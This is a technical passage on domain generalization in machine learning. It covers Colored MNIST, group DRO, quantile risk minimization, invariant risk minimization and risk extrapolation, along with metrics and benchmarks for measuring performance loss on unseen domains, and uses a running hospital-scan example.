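The artificial dataset Colored MNIST shows how guarding against poor performance on the training domains can make a model worse on a new one. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built it from MNIST's images of handwritten digits. They labeled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They also colored each image red or green. The color agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

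| Rule | Error, 90% domain | Error, 80% domain | Worst training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the color | 10% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Follow the shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Minimizing worst-group error selects color over shape, because color's worst training error is 20% and shape's is 25%. A model that uses both features still does better by following color whenever the two disagree, because in the domain where color is 80% accurate, only color is right on 20% of images and only shape is right on 15%. The resulting model misclassifies 90% of the test images.

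The guarantee about mixtures still holds here. In any mixture of the two training domains, color agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, so predicting the label from color gives an error of at most 20%. The guarantee doesn't cover the test domain because it is not such a mixture. More training images from the same two domains would only make the model more certain to rely on color.

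Trained networks behave much as this calculation predicts. Krueger and colleagues' group DRO model was 88.9% accurate in training and 22.3% accurate on the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% and 17.1% for a network trained the ordinary way. A network given only grayscale images, which therefore could not use color, reached 73.0% on the test domain.

### Assumptions that would justify transfer

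Something has to connect the new domain to the old ones. Three assumptions are common, and each supports a different conclusion about hospital D:

| Assumption | What it says about D | What the developers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | D's data are a mixture of data from A, B and C | D's error is at most the worst training error |
| Common distribution | D and the training hospitals are independent draws from one population of hospitals | D's error is probably within a range that they can estimate from enough hospitals |
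| Invariance | some feature has the same relation to disease at D as at A, B and C | a model that uses only that feature will keep working at D |

These assumptions can hold at the same time. If nothing connects the domains, no method can work, as the impossibility results for adaptation also show.

### A common distribution of domains

The common-distribution assumption says that the training domains and the new domain are all drawn from a population of domains with distribution $Q$. If the domains are hospitals, for example, it treats them as draws from a population of hospitals, just as ordinary statistics treats patients as draws from a population of patients. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced the assumption in 2011 in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*.

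The number of domains then matters as well as the number of examples. Suppose the developers test a finished model at three hospitals not used in training, and a fourth hospital then installs it. All four are draws from the same population, so each is equally likely to have the highest error. The chance that the model does worse at the fourth hospital than at all three tested hospitals is therefore 1 in 4, even if each of the three supplied a million scans. With 19 tested hospitals, the chance falls to 1 in 20. Errors at the training hospitals, A, B and C, are a poorer guide to the error at a new hospital than errors at the tested hospitals, because training fitted the model to A, B and C.

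Under this assumption, developers could minimize the expected error over $Q$, but a model with a good average may still do very badly at some hospitals. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that the worst case is too conservative an alternative. Their proposal, quantile risk minimization (QRM), looks for the model that performs well with a chosen probability $\alpha$:

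$$\min_f\; \inf\left\{\, t : \Pr_{d \sim Q}\left[R_d(f) \le t\right] \ge \alpha \,\right\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the quantity to minimize is the lowest error rate $t$ that at least 90% of domains stay within. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is the median, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the worst case. A made-up population of ten equally likely hospitals shows how much depends on $\alpha$:

| Model | Error at nine hospitals | Error at the tenth | Mean | 90% quantile | Worst |
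|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 40% | 11.2% | 8% | 40% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

QRM with $\alpha = 0.9$ selects model 1 and would do so even if the tenth hospital's error were 100%. The hospital whose error it ignores may well have unusual patients or an old scanner. A high quantile is therefore a reasonable guarantee for a randomly chosen new hospital, but a poor way to protect a particular minority domain.

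Nobody knows $Q$, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of risks from the training domains. Their algorithm centers a bell curve on each training domain's risk, adds the curves up, and minimizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the total. The total extends past the largest training risk, so the estimate allows for a new domain with a higher risk than any training domain. How far it extends depends on the width of the bell curves, which the developers must choose.

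Their main theorem separates two sources of error. If $\hat{F}_f^{-1}$ is the estimated quantile function of model $f$'s risk and $F_f^{-1}$ the true one, then with high probability

$$\sup_f \left| F_f^{-1}(\alpha - \epsilon_2) - \hat{F}_f^{-1}(\alpha) \right| \le \epsilon_1 .$$

The error in the risk, $\epsilon_1$, shrinks as each domain supplies more examples, but the error in the probability, $\epsilon_2$, shrinks only as the number of domains grows. With more scans from A, B and C, the developers could estimate the risk at those three hospitals more accurately, but they would learn little more about the population of hospitals.

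In one experiment, Eastwood and colleagues trained on photographs from 243 wildlife cameras, each a separate domain, and tested on photographs from 48 others. The 90th-percentile loss across the test cameras was 2.73 for ordinary training, 3.36 for group DRO, and 1.81 for their method with $\alpha = 0.9$. They caution that the test cameras may not come from the same distribution as the training cameras.

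Colored MNIST has only two training domains, yet the method can still choose shape over color. One version assumes that the risks are normally distributed and estimates their $\alpha$-quantile as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. A classifier that uses color has a mean training error of 15% with a standard deviation of about 7 points, while one that uses shape has a mean of 25% and no spread. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.92, the estimate for color rises above 25%, and the method selects shape.

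The common-distribution assumption explains little of this success. Predicting from color gives 90% error on the test domain, more than ten standard deviations above its mean error on the training domains, so the fitted curve would give such a domain almost no probability. A high $\alpha$ works here because it penalizes any difference in risk between domains, and color is the feature whose usefulness differs between them.

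### Looking for an invariant relation

Methods based on invariance try to use such differences directly. If a feature's relation to the label changes between the training domains, it may well change again in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this idea into a training objective, invariant risk minimization (IRM). A model consists of a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM requires the same classifier to be the best possible one for those features in every training domain:

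$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{d} R_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_d(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } d .$$

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a simplified version of Colored MNIST in which the label, shape and color are each −1 or +1, and the loss is half the squared error. If the model uses only color, its best output is ±0.8 in the domain where color matches the label 90% of the time and ±0.6 in the domain where it matches 80% of the time. No single classifier is best in both domains, so color fails IRM's condition. If the model uses only shape, its best output is ±0.5 in both, so shape passes. A model that ignores both features and always outputs 0 also passes, but its loss is higher, so IRM selects shape.

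The three objectives lead to these losses:

| Objective | Loss, 90% domain | Loss, 80% domain | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Group DRO | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| IRM | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Group DRO lowers the worse of the two training losses from 0.269 to 0.264, but its predictions still depend heavily on color. IRM results in a much higher loss on both training domains, an outcome that no method based only on the training losses would produce.

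Arjovsky and colleagues connect invariance with causation. In one of their examples, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The domains differ in a variance parameter that controls how much $X_1$ and $Y$ vary. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every domain. In a regression on both $X_1$ and $X_2$, the coefficient of $X_2$ is 0.91 when the variance parameter is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20, because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ very well in those domains. If $X_2$ is fixed at a million in a new domain, the regression on both variables predicts a value near a million, while the regression on $X_1$ alone is unaffected.

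The condition can reject a feature only if its relation to the label varies across the training domains. If color had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both training domains, IRM would not have rejected it. If technicians at A, B and C all mark the scans of their sickest patients in the same way, the marker is invariant across the training data, even though D may not use it. Splitting one dataset at random into several "domains" does not help, since every part has the same distribution.

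Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training extends to all domains only for a linear problem. The label must be a linear function of some hidden variables plus noise, and the inputs must be a linear scrambling of those variables and others that may mislead. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them, the theorem needs more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

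training domains, which must also differ enough from each other. For 10 dimensions of which the representation keeps 5, that is more than 7 domains. A model that works on thousands of pixels could need thousands. Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic, since two domains were enough in Colored MNIST, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

The exact problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains an optimization of its own. They therefore train networks on an approximation, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at $w = 1$ and adds a penalty:

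$$\min_\Phi \sum_d \left[ R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_d(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in domain $d$. A model that outputs ±0.7 according to color would have a lower loss with larger outputs in the 90% domain and smaller outputs in the 80% domain, so its derivatives are −0.07 and +0.07. For the shape model with outputs of ±0.5, both derivatives are zero. The color model's training losses add up to 0.51 and the shape model's to 0.75, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the shape model than for this color model once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25.

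### Extrapolating from the differences between domains

Krueger and colleagues start from group DRO's mixtures and extend them. In a mixture, the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. Their method, risk extrapolation, allows weights down to a negative limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\substack{\sum_d \lambda_d = 1 \\ \lambda_d \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \; \sum_d \lambda_d R_d(\theta)$$

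A lower limit of zero on the weights gives group DRO. For the hospital model with errors of 9% on A, 10% on B and 12% on C, a limit of −1 allows weights of −1 on A, −1 on B and 3 on C. The combined error is 3 × 12% − 9% − 10%, or 17%. This figure applies only to a hospital that differs from A and B in the same way as C does, but to a greater degree.

The Colored MNIST test domain is this kind of extrapolation. With a weight of 8 on the 80% domain and −7 on the 90% domain, the agreement between color and label is 8 × 80% − 7 × 90%, or 10%. The same weights give the color rule an error of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10%, or 90%, and leave the shape rule's error at 25%. The method correctly selects the shape rule over the color rule for any limit below −0.5, so the limit does not need to be as low as −7.

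The formula can guard against extrapolated domains that could never exist. For example, weights of 10 and −9 would make color agree with the label −10% of the time. A very low limit on the weights in effect forces all the training risks to be equal.

Krueger and colleagues found a simpler variant, V-REx, more stable. It adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_d R_d(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\left(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\right)$$

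The color rule's training errors of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule's errors add up to 0.5 with no variance, so training favors the shape rule once $\beta$ exceeds 80. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks also reveal causes in a linear model if the training domains include three different interventions on every input variable, which would be hard to get from a set of hospitals.

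On Colored MNIST, the two versions of risk extrapolation and IRM all learned to rely mostly on shape:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Risk extrapolation with a weight limit | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

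These scores need some caution because Krueger and colleagues report that they tuned on the test domain to get some of their results, which developers could not do for an unseen hospital. DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite, includes a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain takes a turn as the test domain. When Krueger and colleagues chose the settings there using only the training domains, V-REx scored 52.1%, ordinary training 52.0% and IRM 51.8%.

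Test accuracy also depends on the parameters from which training starts. Eastwood and colleagues compared networks that started from random parameters with networks that first received ordinary training. The preliminary training raised test accuracy from 52.5% to 69.7% for IRM, from 55.2% to 71.6% for V-REx and from 53.4% to 71.4% for their own method, but only from 27.3% to 29.0% for Group DRO. An objective can therefore favor the right feature even when a network trained on it fails to learn that feature.

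### How the invariance methods fail

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. They change the numbers so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while color agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the training domains and 10% in the test domain. Exact IRM again ignores color. But IRMv1 approximates a condition that involves only a common scaling of the outputs, and a rule that uses both features also satisfies that condition. This rule predicts the label that the shape indicates, with an output of 0.956 if the color indicates the same label and 0.294 if it does not.

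| Objective | Loss, 80% domain | Loss, 75% domain | Loss, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scaling condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The rule passes because it has two adjustable numbers, and two training domains impose only two equations on them. More domains of the same kind would not exclude it, because each domain's equation is linear in the rate at which color agrees with the label, so a rule that satisfies it at two rates satisfies it at all of them. This does little practical harm in this example. All three rules follow shape when shape and color disagree, so each is wrong on 10% of the images in every domain, and they differ only in confidence.

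Nonlinear networks can get around the IRM penalty in a different way. As Kamath and colleagues describe it, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a model that nearly matches IRM on the training domains but does no better than ordinary training on domains far from them. The construction requires training domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize them. Such a network could use only invariant features on inputs that resemble the training data and every available feature on all other inputs. This would barely affect the penalty, which is computed only on training data. IRM would then give no protection at hospital D, which has a new scanner.

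Kamath and colleagues also call IRM extremely fragile to finite samples. Even if shape agrees with the label in exactly 75% of cases in every domain, it might agree in 74.6% of the images collected from one domain and 75.3% of those from another. The condition, if applied strictly, would then reject shape too.

Risk extrapolation shares group DRO's weakness with noisy domains. If hospital C's error is 12% only because its scans are blurry, the model can equalize risks only by doing worse at A and B, which would mean more wrong diagnoses there without helping anyone at C. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this and found that IRM did better than their method when some domains were inherently noisier.

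IRM has trouble with covariate shift because every feature can then satisfy its invariance condition, leaving it no basis for rejecting any of them. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx outperformed IRM in variants of Colored MNIST that also changed how common certain digits, classes or shades were. They then tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants. A developer with no test domain to help with tuning would still be unlikely to find a setting that worked.

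One response to these failures is to change the invariance condition. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes an alternative called MRI and compares it with IRMv1 on two versions of Colored MNIST. With the better of two optimization procedures for each method, the test loss on the first version was 0.64 for MRI and 0.69 for IRMv1. On the second, it was 0.29 for MRI and 0.47 for IRMv1. Models that could not use the misleading feature had losses of 0.58 on the first version and 0.24 on the second. MRI's practical advantage on the first version is small, because a classifier that gives each label a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

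Another reply is that the failures concern IRMv1 more than the principle behind it. Exact IRM finds the right rule in Kamath and colleagues' two-feature example, and Arjovsky and colleagues had already asked whether linear classifiers might allow non-invariant predictors. But nobody can apply exact IRM to a large network, and Kamath and colleagues also show that it can choose a worse predictor when several are invariant. A rule that is the best possible in every domain can still have different losses across domains, and IRM compares rules only by their training losses.

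### Bounds from a causal diagram

Developers can state which relations they expect to be invariant, rather than rely on training to find them, and calculate what follows. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) does this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Developers mark each variable whose mechanism, the process that produces it, might differ between a training domain and the new one, and they assume that the mechanisms of all unmarked variables are the same in both.

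The diagram and the training data are usually consistent with many possible new domains, so Jalaldoust and colleagues search for the one on which a given classifier does worst. They simulate every domain, including the unseen one, using a small neural network for each variable's mechanism. The simulated training domains must reproduce the real training data, and domains that share a mechanism must use the same network for it. The search then adjusts the mechanisms that are free to change to maximize the classifier's error in the simulated new domain. With enough data and a successful search, this maximum is the lowest upper bound on the classifier's error in the unseen domain that the assumptions can justify.

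On Colored MNIST, the only marked variable is color. A rule that follows color has a ceiling of 100%, since the new domain might give every image the misleading color. A rule that follows shape has a ceiling of 25%. The three networks trained on colored images fall between these, and their ceilings are higher than their errors on the usual test domain:

| Training method | Error on the usual test domain | Estimated worst case |
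|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | about 95% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | about 90% |
| IRM | 33.1% | about 65% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 27.0% | 25% |

A model's error on one test domain is not its worst case. The usual test had missed only IRM's failure. Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM model seemed to transfer fairly well, with an error of 29.2% in training, where color agreed with the label about 85% of the time, and 33.1% in testing, where it agreed 10% of the time. But Jalaldoust and colleagues found a possible domain in which their IRM model did worse than guessing. The two columns come from separately trained models, which probably accounts for part of the difference. If only the rate of agreement changed, a straight line through Arjovsky and colleagues' two errors would reach just 34% when color never agreed with the label. Jalaldoust and colleagues allow other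 changes in how images get their colors, but their model may also have relied more on color in the first place.

The same search can train a classifier. Causal Robust Optimization alternates between finding the worst possible domain for the current classifier and retraining the classifier to do well on all the domains found so far. On Colored MNIST, the first generated domain had green images almost always labeled 1, so the classifier learned to use color. The next domain reversed the association. After training on both, the classifier ignored color, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues stress that this is not a fair comparison with IRM or group DRO, because their method is given the information that color may change.

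That information can also lead to a better choice than using causes alone. In another of their examples, ten variables cause the label, but random noise limits how well they predict it. A second kind of variable, $W$, depends on the same noise, but its mechanism may change. A third, $Z$, usually copies the label and otherwise copies $W$, and its mechanism is the same everywhere. Three rules had these errors:

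| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Use only the causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Use only $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Predicting from the causes gives a stable error, but predicting with $Z$, an effect of the label, gives a much lower error in all three domains. Arjovsky and colleagues argue for causal features on the assumption that any input's mechanism may change. Here the developers know that $Z$'s mechanism will not change, and Causal Robust Optimization selected the rule that uses $Z$. The search found a possible domain in which the rule with the lowest training errors has an error of 90%.

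To use this method for hospital D, the developers would need to know which parts of the process from patient to diagnosis might differ there. They might mark the scanner as a possible difference but assume that D's radiologists apply the same criteria as those at A, B and C. If D's radiologists use stricter criteria, the calculated ceiling does not apply to D, and no amount of data from A, B and C would reveal the mistake.

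## Measuring how much a model loses on an unseen domain

Once hospital D has labeled a few hundred of its own scans, the developers can measure the model's accuracy there directly. If the model is right on 95% of A's scans and 88% of D's, the 7-point drop may come from D's scans being harder to read rather than from the change of hospital, and a model trained at D might have done no better.

### Source drop and target drop

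Calderon and colleagues use two measures to tell these cases apart. Let $SS$ be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, and $ST$ the score of that model on the target domain. Let $TT$ be the score of the same kind of model trained and tested on the target. Then

$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST .$$

In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 for each. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, so the target drop for B is 5. A model trained on C would score only 70 on C, so the target drop for C is −5, meaning the model trained on A does better on C than the model trained on C.

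The two drops differ by $SS - TT$, which is how much harder the target is than the source for models trained at home. B is 10 points harder than A and C is 20 points harder. Each drop can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations, which Calderon and colleagues illustrate with the same three domains:

| Shift | $SS$ | $TT$ | $ST$ | Source drop | Target drop | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
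| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | classic |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | observed |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 75 | −5 | 5 | unobserved |
| B to A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 | no challenge |

The shift from C to B is the easiest to misjudge because the model's score rises, so nobody has a reason to look for a problem. Yet a model trained on B would score 5 points higher.

The target drop is close to the regret that Agarwal and Zhang minimize in training. Both have the limitation that they can be small at a hospital where many diagnoses are wrong.

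The target drop also depends on how much data the local model is trained on. Suppose a model trained on 100 of Hospital D's scans is right 80% of the time, and one trained on 10,000 is right 94% of the time. The developers' model, at 88%, has a target drop of −8 points against the first and 6 points against the second. Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same number of training examples for every domain within a task. Hospital D would have to label a training set before anyone could compute its target drop, and by then the developers could use those scans to adapt the model.

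### Drops in seven language tasks

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks, each divided into five or six domains, mostly by topic. They tested 18 models on more than 14,000 shifts. Twelve were fine-tuned on the source domain, and the other six were larger language models given a few source examples in the prompt. All 18 date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the drops are now mainly of historical interest.

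The tasks differed enormously. For DeBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model with 435 million parameters, the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) were:

| Task | Average at home | Average on new domains | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 96.2 | 94.1 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.4 | 88.9 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
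| Question answering | 74.5 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 72.0 | 50.2 | 21.8 | 35.5 | 34.5 |

In aspect-based sentiment, the model must find the words that name what a reviewer is judging, such as a laptop's battery, and predict whether the opinion is favorable. Those words change with the product, which probably explains much of the loss. Some of the loss may come from inconsistent labels, because the domains for this task come from several datasets whose annotators may have followed different rules.

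The other tasks might show larger drops under less controlled conditions, because Calderon and colleagues kept the mix of labels the same in every domain. When they let the share of unanswerable questions vary from 5% to 40% between topics, DeBERTa-large's average drop in question answering rose only from 0.4 to 0.8, but its worst target drop rose from 2.7 to 15.8.

The average source drop and the average target drop are equal when every domain serves as both source and target, because each home score then counts equally in both averages. In the three-domain example, both drops average 2.5 over the six possible shifts. Over just the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 and the target drop averages 1.7. Researchers often test robustness on challenge sets, which are collections of deliberately difficult examples, and report only the source drop. Calderon and colleagues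 argue that this practice makes models seem less robust than they are.

They also found that the target drop varied less from shift to shift. In question generation by fine-tuned models, its standard deviation was 0.46, against 2.29 for the source drop. The definitions imply a condition for this. If every domain serves in both roles, $SS$ and $TT$ have the same variance, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(SS-ST) - \mathrm{Var}(TT-ST) = 2\left[\mathrm{Cov}(ST,TT) - \mathrm{Cov}(ST,SS)\right].$$

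The target drop is therefore the steadier measure when a model's score on a new domain depends more on how hard that domain is than on how well the model did on its training domain. For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between $ST$ and $TT$ was at least 0.68 in five of the seven tasks, while the correlation between $ST$ and $SS$ was never above 0.31.

### Fine-tuned models and models with examples in the prompt

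A language model that reads four examples from the source domain has less to unlearn than one whose parameters were fitted to thousands. Calderon and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the best fine-tuned model for each task on the same three domains:

| Task | Fine-tuned, home | Fine-tuned, new | GPT-4, home | GPT-4, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
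| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |

In aspect-based sentiment, the fine-tuned model lost 27.2 points and GPT-4 only 3.1, but their scores on the new domain were less than a point apart. GPT-4 looks more robust mainly because it scored much lower on the source domain. Reports of a drop should therefore include both scores. Calderon and colleagues found that, for summarizing posts and writing titles, more training data raised scores on both the source and new domains but also made the drop larger, so a developer judging by the drop alone would have rejected an improvement.

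GPT-4's small drops also measure something narrower, because "home" here means only that the examples in the prompt came from the test domain. GPT-4 may have read plenty of text from all three domains in pretraining. With only 200 test examples per domain, a score near 95 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-4's half-point drop in sentiment could be due to chance. None of the fine-tuned models had more than a billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of model size.

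*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a more recent study, covers a larger fine-tuned model. It tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving one dataset at a time out of training. A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.4 percentage points lower on the held-out datasets than under the usual evaluation. Seven standard remedies changed the held-out score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, though they were not exhaustively tuned. Removing the directions in the model's internal features that identify the dataset lowered the score, apparently because those directions also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. Because the study covers only one task, it provides little evidence of how common such losses are.

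### Accuracy on the line

If the developers have several candidate models, they will want to know whether the best one at hospitals A, B and C is also likely to be best at D. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied this question with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution, and plotted one against the other.

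For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a rising line. $R^2$, the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 0.997 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a later reproduction of it. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years, even though Miller and colleagues scored the models there by their accuracy in the worst region. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but hardly ever off it. The line usually lay below the one marking equal accuracy on both datasets, so the models still lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

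This can be true even though Calderon and colleagues found that home scores hardly predict scores on a new domain. They held the model fixed and varied the domains, whereas Miller and colleagues held the pair of domains fixed and varied the models. A model's 95% at A may be a poor guide to its score at D, but a model that beats another at A will usually beat it at D too.

The line also gives a standard for judging methods that claim to improve robustness. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the new domain lies above what the line predicts from its accuracy on the old one:

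$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_T(f) - \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)) + b\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a line to ordinary models. The transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a straight line in plain accuracy would eventually leave the possible range. In a made-up case with $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.5$, two models compare as follows:

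| Model | Old domain | New domain | Source drop | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 79% | 11 | 74% | about 5 |
| 2 | 95% | 84% | 11 | 84% | about 0 |

Both models drop by 11 points, but only model 1 does better on the new domain than we would expect from its accuracy on the training domains. Whatever changed in its training may be worth applying to model 2. Until then, model 2 is the better choice for D's patients.

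The relation is weakest in the case closest to hospital D. In Camelyon17, models trained on tissue images from several hospitals must detect tumors in images from a hospital absent from training. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

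Pretraining can also change the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, but on satellite images both kinds followed the same line. Researchers therefore have to check the line for each pair of domains, which requires labeled data from the new domain.

### The objection to benchmarks with a line

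If models rely on a shortcut that fails on the new domain, their accuracy there should not rise linearly with their accuracy on the training domains. On Colored MNIST, for example, the models that rely most on color should do best on the training domains and worst on the test domain.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. They show that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the unseen domain no longer rises in line with accuracy on the training domains. A dataset where the two clearly rise together therefore can't test for reliance on shortcuts, and most of the leading datasets they audited were of this kind. If they are right, the fact that ordinary training often gets the best scores on these benchmarks isn't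 evidence that it resists shortcuts.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of lung images in which patients with a collapsed lung often already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube would score well on similar images but could miss a collapsed lung in patients who haven't been treated yet.

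Despite this objection, a benchmark with a line still measures important losses, such as those that occur when a camera has a new angle or a satellite image comes from a later year. A line can also disappear for reasons unrelated to whether the benchmark is a good test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the line's slope. On the paper's version of Colored MNIST, the relation was rising when few training labels were wrong and falling when many were. With many wrong labels, it still rose if training stopped before the network had memorized them. Stanford HAI passes on the advice to prefer benchmarks without a line, but developers who follow it should also find out why the line is missing.

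*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) had already disputed one possible defense of the existing benchmarks, that harmful shortcuts must be rare in practice because accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unseen domains often rise together along a line in real data. The paper found trade-offs between the two accuracies in real datasets. An earlier large-scale study had seen none, but the paper argued that researchers can easily overlook them, especially if they choose models by accuracy on familiar data.

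Averaging over the test set is one way to overlook a trade-off. Suppose 70% of D's patients have features that better models read better, and the other 30% lack a marker that better models have learned to rely on:

| Model | Accuracy at A | D, first 70% | D, other 30% | D, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 85% | 70% | 65% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 74% |

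The last column rises with accuracy at A, although three in ten patients get worse diagnoses from each better model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method called OODSelect to look for such subsets in standard benchmarks, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They found some with correlations as low as −0.9, and in some benchmarks the subset was more than half of the test set.

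A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so their existence alone proves little. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues respond that the subsets are semantically coherent. The subsets also differ from the images that models most often get wrong, for which the correlation is close to zero. The size of the subsets is stronger evidence against the claim that harmful shortcuts are rare.

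Calderon and colleagues argue that challenge sets full of difficult examples exaggerate the loss on new domains, while Salaudeen and his coauthors argue that benchmarks lacking a particular kind of difficulty conceal it. In both cases, a benchmark's overall score depends on which shifts its builders happened to include. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites evidence from another benchmark, NICO++, that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

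### Average, worst domain or quantile

Once the developers have scores from several new domains, they still have to summarize them, and the choice of summary can change which model wins. PACS is a widely used benchmark in which a model trains on three styles of picture and is tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies by style, including these for ordinary training (ERM) and three published alternatives:

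| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 76.0 | 95.9 | 77.1 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| SAGM | 87.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 81.0 | 86.4 | 80.7 |
| GMoE | 89.9 | 83.7 | 98.9 | 76.7 | 87.3 | 76.7 |
| DynMoE | 89.0 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 71.7 | 85.2 | 71.7 |

GMoE has the highest average of the four, but SAGM scores 4 points higher on the worst style. DynMoE beats ERM on average but scores more than 4 points lower on the worst style. SAGM's score on sketches has an uncertainty of 3.2 points, so its lead there may not hold.

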